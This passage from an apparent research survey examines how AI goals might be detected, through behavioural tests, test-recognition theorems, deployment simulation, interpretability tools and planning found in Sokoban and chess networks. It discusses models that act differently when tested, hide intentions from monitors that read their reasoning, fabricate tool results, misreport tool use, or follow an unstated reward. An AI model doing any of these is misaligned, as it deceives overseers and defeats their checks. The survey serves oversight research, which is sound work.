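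"Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models" scores models on how fully they use their abilities to pursue a given goal. It covers eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, tested in March and April 2025 on tasks involving blocks. Most didn't fully use their abilities, even though no task had more than five blocks. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not nearly enough to make it use its abilities fully. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, and the models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about a model.

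These models are now several generations old, but the method would work on newer ones. Its main limitation for the question of hidden agency is that it measures only effort towards the goal in the prompt. A low score may mean that a model has little drive, or that it has a different one, such as a trained habit of finishing quickly. The method also assumes that models try harder on the small separate tasks than on the large one. A model that held back equally on both would seem less able than it is, and could score close to 1.

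### One behaviour, many goals

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to work out an agent's rewards from its behaviour. Ng and Russell, who introduced it, noted that infinitely many reward functions can fit the same behaviour in a given environment. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates the causes of this ambiguity.

Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Four squares with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 lead to the same choices as four squares with rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, because only the units and the zero point have changed. Experiments can never remove another part of the ambiguity, because any action is optimal for an agent that gets the same reward everywhere. Strictly speaking, behaviour can't rule out that a system is indifferent to everything. This seldom matters in practice, as the mouse's score shows, because an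 indifferent mouse would be very unlikely to find the cheese a hundred times in a row.

The remaining ambiguity is between goals that really differ. Amin and Singh describe an agent that always takes the shortest route to a square *x*. It may value only *x*, or it may also value a square *y*, though less, and pass through *y* whenever that doesn't make the route to *x* any longer. Nobody can tell which by watching it in this maze, but an experimenter who moves the walls may find that the agent goes to *y* when *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* is at most four. Each observation rules out the reward functions under which some other action would have been better, and testing the agent in more mazes rules out more of them.

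With enough freedom, an experimenter can find the agent's rewards to any desired precision. Amin and Singh prove this with a procedure that first gives the agent choices between pairs of states. The preferred state in each pair goes on to the next round, as in a knockout tournament, until only the best is left. A similar tournament finds the worst. The experimenter then offers the agent a choice between staying in some other state and taking a gamble that leads to either the best state or the worst. The odds at which the agent switches between staying and gambling show how much it values that state. Each experiment can test many states at once, so few rounds are needed. With 1,000 states, it takes about ten rounds to find the best, ten more to find the worst, and seven rounds of gambles to measure all the other values to within 1% of the full range.

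The proof needs very strong assumptions. The agent has to act optimally in every environment, and its rewards have to stay the same from one to the next. The experimenter has to be able to make any action lead anywhere, which Amin and Singh call unrealistic. They also tested an experimenter who could only put up walls in a ten-by-ten grid, where the highest reward on any square was 10. The best estimate of the rewards from a single maze was wrong by more than 5 on at least one square, so they had the experimenter use a series of mazes.

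The list of states also has to include what the agent cares about. A model that cares about what its developers will do after the experiment may choose its answers to influence them, and the procedure would then recover the wrong values even if applied correctly.

### Predicting choices in a new situation

Safety testers may not need to know a system's goal if they can predict what it will do. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how far observing a system in one environment lets people predict what it will do after the environment changes. They assume that the system has an internal model of the world, that it chooses the action this model predicts will score best, and that the model is right about the effects of each action in the original environment.

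In their example, an AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the training environment, 40% of patients recover with A and 60% with B. The AI will now treat patients who take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a certain level. Two in every five training patients already had that level. Of those two, one recovers with A and both recover with B. For the other three, the data don't show what would have happened at that level. The AI may therefore expect A to work for anywhere from 20% to 80% of the new patients, and B for anywhere from 40% to 100%. These ranges overlap, so an observer can't tell which treatment the AI will choose, however many training patients they have watched it treat.

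The ranges narrow if the new situation was common in training. If nine in ten training patients had already had that blood pressure, with the same recovery rates among them, the range would be 45% to 55% for A and 90% to 100% for B. The observer could then be sure that the AI would choose B. Watching the AI in several environments also narrows the ranges. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the observer knows only that part of the environment has changed, and not how, no amount of earlier behaviour rules out any choice.

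All this assumes that the observer knows which score the system is trying to maximise. Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI that has developed its own measure of recovery, which overlaps with the official one. If at least 90% of patients who recover by the official measure also recover by the AI's, the observer's predictions become somewhat less precise. The predictions become worthless if the observer knows nothing about how the two measures are related, which is the case for someone who suspects a hidden goal and has only behaviour to go on.

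### Systems that may recognise a test

These results leave out the possibility that a system behaves differently because someone is testing it. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, February 2026) adds this possibility and defines "normative indistinguishability" as the case where models with different underlying values produce exactly the same distribution of test results.

Its theorem assumes that testers see the model's behaviour in only a finite set of conversations, and that the model can respond to cues correlated with being tested, such as the format of a prompt. It also assumes that two possible models behave alike in every tested conversation but differently in some others. It follows that no test of this kind can show which of the two the testers have.

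In the proof, the probability of a test transcript is the probability of each message the tester sends times the probability of each reply, averaged over the cues the test might contain. The tester's messages depend only on the conversation so far, and the two models give the same replies with the same probabilities for every tested conversation and cue. Each transcript therefore has the same probability under both models, so no way of judging transcripts can tell the models apart better than a coin toss, however many times the same tests are repeated.

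The result depends almost entirely on the third assumption. Two models that differ only where nobody has tested them will pass the same tests, whether or not they can recognise a test. The cues offer a reason why such a pair might exist and why adding more recognisable tests might not distinguish them. The theorem doesn't establish how likely training is to produce the worse model. Santos-Grueiro presents it as a conditional result and doesn't claim that compliant models are deceptive.

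A second result in the paper limits how differently a model can behave in tests and in real use when it has little information about which it is in. Let *I* be the information, in nats, that all the model's inputs give about this, with the two equally likely beforehand. The probability of any action can then differ between tests and real use by at most √(2*I*). With *I* = 0.005, the difference is at most 10 percentage points. This bound is useful for common behaviours but much less so for rare ones. To guarantee a difference of no more than one in 10,000, testers would have to reduce *I* to 0.000000005, which means making the test almost perfectly realistic.

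If testers can inspect a model's internals, the assumption that they see only inputs and outputs no longer holds. Two models can give the same answers but compute them differently, as the two route-finders do on small grids. A model that behaves differently under test also has to register the cue in its activations during the test. But testers can still run only a finite number of tests, and looking inside helps only if the two models differ internally on the inputs they examine. Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that current tools are good enough to give guarantees.

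### What a clean record rules out

Even if a model never recognises a test, tests can miss rare behaviour. If a behaviour occurs independently with probability *p* in each use, the chance that *n* tests all miss it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because ln 0.05 is about −3. After 10,000 independent tests with no sign of the behaviour, testers can therefore be 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than about 3 in 10,000 uses. That limit would still allow about 3,000 occurrences in 10 million uses. To lower it to one in 10 million, they would need about 30 million tests without an occurrence.

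OpenAI similarly reports for its own work that a behaviour with a true rate of about 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 samples. The calculation assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use and that whoever checks the results would recognise the behaviour. If a model acts differently whenever it notices a test, 10,000 clean results put no upper limit on how often the behaviour occurs elsewhere.

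Developers can make tests resemble real use by building them from real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe how OpenAI does this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Researchers take conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. Automated graders then count how often the replies show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool. After the release, the same graders examine real conversations with the new model, so the researchers can check the misbehaviour rates they forecast. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

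OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares the replay method with OpenAI's older tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts, in 13 cases where the rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay method correctly predicted whether the behaviour would become more or less common in 12 of the 13 cases, and the older tests did so in seven. The rates forecast by the replay method were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5.

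For the GPT-5.4 model, though, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming nothing would change from the previous model, although they were better for most of the behaviours whose rates changed substantially. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They think most of their large errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product, which they can probably reduce.

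A more basic limit is that the method can miss rare behaviour. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure anything that occurs in fewer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages would contain no example about 37% of the time. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays.

The method may also miss goals that a model pursues over a long session. The main study replayed one reply per conversation and left out business customers and coding agents. OpenAI ran a separate test on 120,000 of its employees' coding sessions, with another model imitating the responses of the software tools. An automated judge could hardly tell the simulated sessions from real ones. But the graders often depend on the model's written reasoning to recognise deception, so they could overlook a model that left its intentions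 out of that reasoning.

OpenAI still relies on adversarial testing for the rarest failures. Testers try to provoke the behaviour instead of waiting for it to occur, which can uncover failures that random sampling would miss. But this usually requires writing unusual scenarios, and models recognise artificial tests far more easily than replayed conversations.

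## How researchers read and alter a network's internal state

Behavioural tests can't distinguish two models that give the same answers, but examining their activations might. Each activation in the residual stream is a list of several thousand numbers, and no single number means much alone. *J-Space* (2026), an introductory article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, explains that a concept often behaves like a direction. For example, an activation further along the "Spanish" direction represents Spanish more strongly. Researchers look for such directions and test what each one does by moving activations along it.

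### Probes

A probe starts from activations that a researcher has labelled. To find out whether a model represents the truth of statements, for example, the researcher runs it on thousands of statements, records an activation for each and labels it "true" or "false". The researcher then fits a classifier, often

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*).

Here *h* is the activation, *w* is a list of weights of the same length, and *b* is a single number. Fitting adjusts *w* and *b* until *p* is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, 2 and −1, and the fitted probe had *w* = (1.5, 0.5) and *b* = −1. Then *w* · *h* + *b* = 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and σ(1.5) = 0.82, so the probe gives an 82% chance that the statement is true. The researcher tests the probe on statements not used in the fitting.

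A probe can do well on this check without finding what the researcher was looking for. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical categories. Many words nearly always belong to the same category, so the probe may get the category right just by identifying the word. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a safeguard called a control task, in which the researcher gives each word a random label and trains another probe on those labels. If that probe does just as well, the first one may only have memorised words.

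Even an accurate probe shows only that a simple classifier can extract the information from the network's internal state. The network itself may not use that information.

### Changing the activations

To test whether a model uses some information, researchers change its activations partway through the network and let the remaining layers run as usual. Suppose *h* is the activation vector and *d* is a direction of length 1. Researchers can add a multiple of *d* to get *h* + *λd*, where *λ* sets the strength, which is called steering. They can also remove the component of *h* along *d*, which leaves *h* − (*d* · *h*)*d*, or swap one concept for another. If the output changes as their hypothesis predicts, they have evidence that the model was using that part of the activation.

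*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) takes one such experiment as its standard for a good explanation. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Something that looked like a representation of Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced it with a representation of California, the model answered "Sacramento". The experiment could have failed, which would have counted against the explanation. One weakness is that the researchers found these representations using a second network trained to imitate the model. But "Sacramento" came from the original model, so the test didn't depend entirely on the imitation.

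A large enough change to its internal state will disrupt any network, so careful researchers also test random changes of the same size and check that the output still makes sense.

Probes and interventions can give very different results. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) studied six sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, each at eight stages of training. The probes ranked a positive example above a negative one at least 98% of the time, even at the earliest stage. But in 43 of the 48 combinations of size and stage, adding the probe's own direction to the activations had no more effect on the answers than adding a random one, and in four others it made the answers worse. The models may still have used the information, because the direction that best separates two groups of activations may not be the one that later layers respond to, and Xun changed the activations at only one place in the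 network.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only what someone thought to label. A sparse autoencoder learns its own list of features from unlabelled activations. It approximates each activation as a sum,

*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …,

where each *d* is a direction that stays the same for all inputs and each *f* is how active that feature is on this one. Training rewards the autoencoder for getting close to *h* and penalises it for using many features at once. The penalty matters because a network seems to represent more concepts than it has numbers in an activation, so their directions have to overlap. If only a few concepts are active at a time, it may still be possible to tell them apart.

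The features come without names, so a person or another model looks at the texts on which a feature is most active, works out what they have in common and writes a label. Šekrst and Geld point out that training does not require features to make sense to people, and that a label can describe something that tends to accompany what the feature responds to. Such a label may work well until the model is given different kinds of text.

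Sparse autoencoders can also help researchers examine a probe. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open Google model, to label factual statements "True" or "False" incorrectly. They ranked an autoencoder's 16,384 features by how closely each aligned with an existing probe for truth, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. Twelve features were in the top 100 of both rankings, which is far more than chance would produce but still a small overlap.

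Tiwari and colleagues then removed groups of features and counted how many answers changed. Removing 16 features from the top of both lists changed 13% of answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the removals hadn't simply broken it. The gap between the shared features and the probe-only features was smaller when the researchers chose the features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half. In that test, removing the shared features changed 12% of answers, and removing the probe-only features changed 8.5%.

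Nearly all the changed answers went from "True" to "False", whether or not "False" was correct. The shared features therefore influenced the model's answer, but removing them didn't make the model honest. A probe like this one might still be a useful detector, but its weights are a poor guide to what causes the behaviour it detects.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in July 2026, is the tool that detected "halfway" and "done" while Claude counted to five. It refines an older method, the logit lens, which takes an activation from a middle layer and applies the multiplication that normally comes after the last layer. This skips the remaining layers and gives a score for every token. The logit lens works fairly well near the end of the network, but it often gives nonsense in earlier layers, which represent information differently.

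The Jacobian lens first estimates how an activation at a given layer tends to affect the final one. For layer *l*, it uses the matrix

*J*ₗ = average of [ ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*l*, *t*) ].

The expression in brackets is a table of small effects. It records how much each number in the final layer at token position *t*′ would change if one of the numbers in layer *l* at position *t* changed very slightly. The average covers 1,000 ordinary texts, all positions *t* in them, and every *t*′ that is the same as *t* or later. Researchers compute this matrix once per layer and can then apply it to any activation:

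lens(*h*) = softmax( *W* norm( *J*ₗ*h* ) ).

Here "norm" rescales the result, *W* is the usual final multiplication, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring tokens are the words that this activation would generally make the model more likely to write, now or later.

Averaging over many texts separates the words a model could produce from the word it is about to produce. Suppose a text contains a question about how many legs a web-spinning animal has. Slightly strengthening the model's representation of spiders might raise the score of "8" by 3 points and the score of "spider" by 1. In other texts, the same change would also raise "spider" by about 1, but its other effects would vary. It might raise "web" in one text and "afraid" in another. If only one text in 1,000 contains a question about legs, the average effect is 0.003 on "8" and still about 1 on "spider".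 The lens will therefore list "spider", even when the model is about to write "8".

*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) supports this explanation with measurements on open models. The directions the lens picks out have much more consistent effects across texts and positions than random directions do. However, *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that most of the measured effect comes from a small share of position pairs, many at or near the same token. A concept that matters only much later in a text might therefore contribute little to the average.

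*J-Space* compares the two lenses on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". "Spider" becomes noticeable through the logit lens only after layer 26, while the Jacobian lens already ranks "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24.

### Testing the Jacobian lens

Anyone who already knows the answer to the riddle will find "spider" a convincing reading, so the more important test is whether changing it changes the model's answer. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the researchers measured how strongly each activation contained the lens directions for "spider" and "ant", then swapped the two amounts and changed nothing else. An activation with 4 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant" would end up with 0.5 of "spider" and 4 of "ant". When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude Sonnet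 4.5 gave 8 as its top answer before the swap and 6 after it. Neither animal's name appeared in the prompt or the answer.

The researchers repeated this on 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, each time swapping that step for a random alternative of the same kind. The answer that fitted the new step ranked first in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

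These swaps might have worked only because the "spider" direction contained some of the "8" direction. Swapping "spider" for "ant" would then change the answer directly, even if the model had not reasoned from the animal to its legs. In that case, swapping the animals and swapping the numbers should take effect at the same depth in the network. But swapping the intermediate step, here the animal, typically took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer, so the model seems to compute the animal first.

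This result may not hold for all models. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, includes a partial replication by Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team. He and two colleagues built a Jacobian lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open Chinese model. Their tests on several languages worked, but those on poetry and arithmetic failed. On two-step facts, swapping the final answer was always more effective than swapping the intermediate step, the opposite of what the reasoning explanation predicts. Nanda suspects that the two-step questions were too easy and used pairs, such as France and Paris, whose directions are closely related. He suspects that the other failures may reflect a weaker model or mistakes in the experiment. He still considers the evidence from Claude compelling.

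The lens also gives a rough measure of how many concepts are active in a model at once. The researchers rebuilt activations from lens directions, adding one at a time until the next improved the reconstruction no more than a random direction would. In the middle layers, they typically reached this point at about 25 directions, which together accounted for less than 10% of the variation in the activations.

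Both numbers are easy to misread. After Claude read the single word "shark", the lens also listed "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean", so 25 words may amount to only a few ideas. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present at a time across all the middle layers combined, and only one or two in any single layer.

A small part of an activation can have a large effect. For 90 two-step questions, the researchers represented the intermediate step by a different method, averaging activations from many prompts that implied it. They split this representation into a part made of lens directions and a much larger remainder. Swapping the lens part redirected 61% of answers, and swapping the remainder redirected 28%. When they stopped the remainder from influencing the lens part in later layers, swapping the remainder redirected only 6%.

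The lens takes little compute, but it can list only single tokens and doesn't show how the concepts relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from a correct thought about spiders or a mistaken one.

### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder produces sentences instead of a list of words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the method at Anthropic in May 2026, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The autoencoder consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study.

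The first is the verbalizer. Its prompt asks for a description of an activation, and the activation itself takes the place of one of the prompt's tokens. It writes four or five short passages of text. The second model, the reconstructor, has only the layers up to the one that the activation came from. It receives the text without the activation and has to produce an activation as close as possible to the original. Training minimises the average of

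‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²,

the squared distance between the original activation *h* and the reconstruction *ĥ*. The reconstructor learns from its errors directly. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, and its descriptions score higher when they lead to better reconstructions.

The finished pairs for three Claude models captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. Capturing 70% means the squared error is 30% of what the reconstructor would get by ignoring the text and always producing the average activation.

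This objective doesn't require the description to be true. If there were only two activations, the verbalizer could describe one as "a storm at sea" and the other as "a recipe for soup", whatever they represented, and the reconstructor could learn which phrase went with which activation. Reconstruction would be perfect even if both descriptions were false. Šekrst and Geld's central objection is that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation without correctly explaining what the activation does.

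In some of Anthropic's early experiments, the text turned into gibberish while reconstruction improved. To prevent this, the researchers first train both models on readable summaries, then penalise the verbalizer for moving too far from that style. Claude Opus 4.5 writes the summaries by reading a text that breaks off partway and guessing what a language model would be thinking about at that point. The verbalizer therefore starts by imitating plausible guesses, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

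The researchers also checked whether the two models were using a private code. If the verbalizer's word choice carried hidden information, rewording its descriptions should make reconstruction much worse. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts or translating them into French made it only slightly worse, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the text.

Some of the verbalizer's claims were false. Given a text about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about its details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed about the same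 throughout training.

All these checks concern claims about the text, which a person can verify by reading it. When a description attributes a suspicion or an intention to the model, there is no text to compare it with. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tries to address this problem by giving Qwen a clerical task that a broken tool makes impossible. The researchers keep the cases where the model invents a result without admitting it, and look for phrases such as "mock license records" in descriptions of its activations. But the results varied so much between training runs that the researchers didn't use this test to compare versions of the method.

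Better reconstruction might not fix the problem. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that the reconstruction objective can give the same score to descriptions that fit quite different sets of activations. Suppose each activation were a single number. One description fits −1 and 1 equally often. Another fits 0 three quarters of the time, and −2 and 2 one eighth of the time each. In both cases the best single guess is 0, which gives an average squared error of 1. Lek and colleagues instead train the verbalizer to convey the whole range of possible activations, and on three families of open models this slowed the growth of false claims. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each claim in a description separately, regardless of the reconstruction score.

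Researchers can also test descriptions by intervention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with instructions that contained a formula rewarding even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited descriptions of its activation at the end of the formula so that even numbers were "penalized" instead of rewarded. They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than after a random change.

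In a similar earlier test, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description and got the model to end a rhyme with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. That edit might simply have made mouse-related words more likely. This explanation is less plausible for the result about rewards, because that edit didn't mention odd numbers. The researchers conclude that the description captured what the model believed about the reward. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation affected the choice but think it might represent the instructions rather than a belief, since a sentence in the prompt saying that even numbers lose points could have the same effect. The behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers had trouble reproducing it through Anthropic's public service.

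Natural language autoencoders also require a lot of computation. They generate about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. Fraser-Taliente's team recommends using them to suggest hypotheses, then checking those hypotheses with other methods. Nanda recommends much the same for the Jacobian lens.

### From information to goals

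When researchers report finding a goal or a plan inside a model, they may have shown only that they can decode some information from the model, or also that the model uses that information. Showing that a goal organises the model's choices requires further evidence.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* shows that a representation can be decoded during a task even when the model doesn't rely on it for that task. Claude read Spanish passages that didn't name their language, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task. After the researchers swapped it for "French", Claude identified the passage's language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could still detect an inserted French sentence.

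The researchers could decode "Spanish" in all these tasks, but the model relied on that representation only for some of them. It must have had another representation of the language to continue in Spanish. An intervention that changes nothing therefore shows that the model didn't need that particular representation for that task, but the model may still use the same information in another form.

Finding information about later text inside a model does not by itself show that the model is planning. A model that has read "Once upon a" may contain information about "time" simply because that word comes next. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) notes that information about later text may reflect anticipation, or may just help predict the current word. An intervention that changes both the later text and the words that prepare for it would be stronger evidence of planning.

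Another experiment with Claude examined choice more directly. The model saw a series of choices between A and B that ended in A, and read that the latest outcome had made it happy or sad. It then chose again. The lens listed words such as "repeat" after a happy outcome and "switch" after a sad one, and swapping the corresponding directions reversed the choice in both cases. The model was clearly using a representation of a strategy. But the prompt had told it to consider whether to repeat or switch, and the experiment tested only this kind of decision. A goal should affect many kinds of decisions, in different ways depending on what would achieve it.

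A test for a goal inside a network would change one representation and see whether choices in many unrelated situations shifted to suit the new goal. Anthropic's researchers have run a similar test with facts. They replaced a model's internal representation of "France" with that of "China" and asked for the country's capital, language and continent. The same swap produced "Beijing", "Chinese" and "Asia". Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps gave the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength.

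Arghal and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B a grid task and could decode the approximate position of the goal square from the model's internal state. If a researcher changed the position represented there and the model headed for the new square, that would show that the model uses this information. If the researcher then put a wall in the way and the model found a route around it to the new square, the goal would be organising its moves, though the goal would still have come from the prompt.

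## Planning found inside trained networks

Researchers have run similar tests on a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a small warehouse onto marked squares called targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make a level impossible to finish.

### A Sokoban player with no planner built in

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained the network at DeepMind by model-free reinforcement learning. It received a score for its moves but had no simulator of the game to consult. It had only standard parts, whereas some earlier networks for such games had a planning method, such as a tree of possible moves, built into their design. The network's core is a stack of three layers with a memory, and it runs the stack three times before each move.

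After a billion training steps, the network solved 99% of new levels, each with four boxes on a ten-by-ten grid. A network designed to simulate future steps solved 84%. But a large standard network solved 96%, so a high score doesn't prove that a network plans. Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour alone. They reasoned that a planner should cope with unfamiliar layouts, learn from fairly little data and do better with more time to think, and their network did all three.

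Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a similar network in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. When they made it stand still for the first six steps of a level, it solved an extra 4.7% of levels. The extra time helped most on levels with long solutions and on those where pushing a box onto a target early is tempting but wrong.

The network also gains time to compute by walking in circles. It sometimes returns to where it started without touching a box, even though each step deducts 0.1 points from its score. Getting a box onto a target earns 1 point, and finishing the level earns 10. Taufeeque and colleagues counted 13,702 of these cycles, most of which began in the first five steps of a level. Making the network stand still for six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early cycles. The researchers then replaced individual cycles with the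 same number of steps standing still. In at least 60% of levels, the network made the same moves as it had after the original cycle for at least 30 steps.

This "pacing" is an external sign, since anyone watching the game can see it. It suggests that the network computes something useful while it walks, but doesn't show what. The network may not represent that it is pacing, because a probe trained to detect pacing from its activations worked poorly. Pacing could just be a behavior that training strengthened because the network played better afterwards.

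### Reading and changing the plan

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) looked for the plan itself in another Sokoban network of this type. For each square of the board, one probe used the network's activations to predict the direction in which the player would next push a box off that square, or "never" if there would be no push. Another predicted the direction in which the player would next step onto the square. Drawn on the board as arrows, the predictions tended to form connected routes from boxes to targets. Probes trained on the board itself instead of the activations did far worse, so the network had computed the routes and the probes were mostly reading them.

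When the researchers made the network wait, the arrows became more accurate with each extra round of computation. Several routes grew at once, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. In one level, the arrows first showed an obvious route that turned out to be blocked, and then a longer one that worked.

To test whether the network used these routes, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the player could walk to the boxes by a short or long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or long route. The network normally took the short one. The researchers added the probe's "never" direction to the activations for squares on the short route, and the direction for an arrow pointing down the long route to the activations at its start. Doing this in the last layer made the player walk the long route in 98.8% of trials and push the box along the long route in 80.6%.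 Random directions of similar size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of trials, respectively.

The probes also became accurate at about the point in training when the network began to benefit from thinking time, as one would expect if it used that time to improve its plan.

Taufeeque and colleagues found that their network could recover from interference. In an almost empty level, they used a probe to impose a roundabout route on a box. The network followed that route for four steps, then switched to a simpler route to the target once they stopped interfering. They also couldn't make it push a box against a wall where the box would be stuck for good. A network that only replayed a stored route could not adjust in this way.

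The researchers called their results conclusive evidence that the network makes and uses plans. They were less sure that it searches, because they never found two plans in the activations at the same time, or anything that looked like a score for a plan.

A year later, much of the same team worked out how the plan forms. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that they could read the plan directly from the network's channels, which are grids with one number for every square of the board. A high number in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will move right. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 hold routes. When the researchers erased the values these channels carried over from the previous step, the share of levels solved dropped by 57.6%. It dropped by 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels, compared with 41.3%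 for 37 randomly chosen route channels.

The network first marks a few squares next to each box and each target. Connections between neighbouring squares then extend these marks step by step, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They extend straight lines more strongly than turns. When a route runs into an obstacle, the obstacle produces negative numbers that spread back along the route and erase it, so another route can replace it. If two routes lead away from a box in different directions, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one stays active. When the researchers cut the connections that cause this suppression in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active.

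The researchers understood the mechanism well enough to improve it. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, where routes are fairly short. They got it to solve a 40-by-40 level by making the extending connections 1.4 times as strong.

### Two kinds of mesa-optimizer

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agentic mesa-optimizers exist and offer their network as an example. It fits Hubinger's definition fairly well, since it builds and discards possible routes according to internal numbers that favour reaching the targets. Its objective differs slightly from the training objective, which subtracts 0.1 points for every step, because the internal numbers don't depend on a route's length. The network usually takes the shorter of two routes only because the marks along it join up sooner, and the researchers exploited this to make it take the longer one.

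This difference is harmless, and the network's world is a board with 64 usable squares. The network's design also makes this kind of planning easier to learn, because it has a cell for each square and connects neighbouring cells. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a few other networks and games, but they say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

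A network can be a mesa-optimizer without being much like an agent. Von Oswald and colleagues argued in 2023 that transformers, the type of network behind language models, can learn to run an optimization algorithm on the examples in their input. Suppose the input contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), followed by a 3 whose partner is missing. A network could assume that the second number is always *w* times the first, and look for the *w* that minimises

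½(*w* − 2)² + ½(2*w* − 4)².

Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 moves *w* from 0 to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75. The guess for the missing number rises from 0 to 3, then 4.5, then 5.25, toward 6. Successive layers of a transformer can carry out steps like these while its own weights stay fixed.

Such a network is an optimizer with its own internal objective, so it counts as a mesa-optimizer under a broad reading of the term. But its objective is to fit numbers already in the input. It has no preferences about future states and doesn't choose actions for their consequences. Taufeeque and colleagues likewise say that this isn't agentic behaviour. The Sokoban network, by contrast, computes how its moves will change the board and picks the ones that lead to the targets.

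### Looking ahead in chess

The Sokoban networks are small research models. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero, then the strongest chess engine based on a neural network. The full engine explores possible moves with a human-written search program, which Jenner and colleagues left out. The network alone processes a position once and gives a probability for each legal move, yet it has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

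In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, where Black has to capture it with a pawn. White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. Anyone who doesn't foresee the rook move would think White is giving a knight away. Leela treats each of the 64 squares like a token, so the researchers could test whether its activations for h4 affect its decision to play g6.

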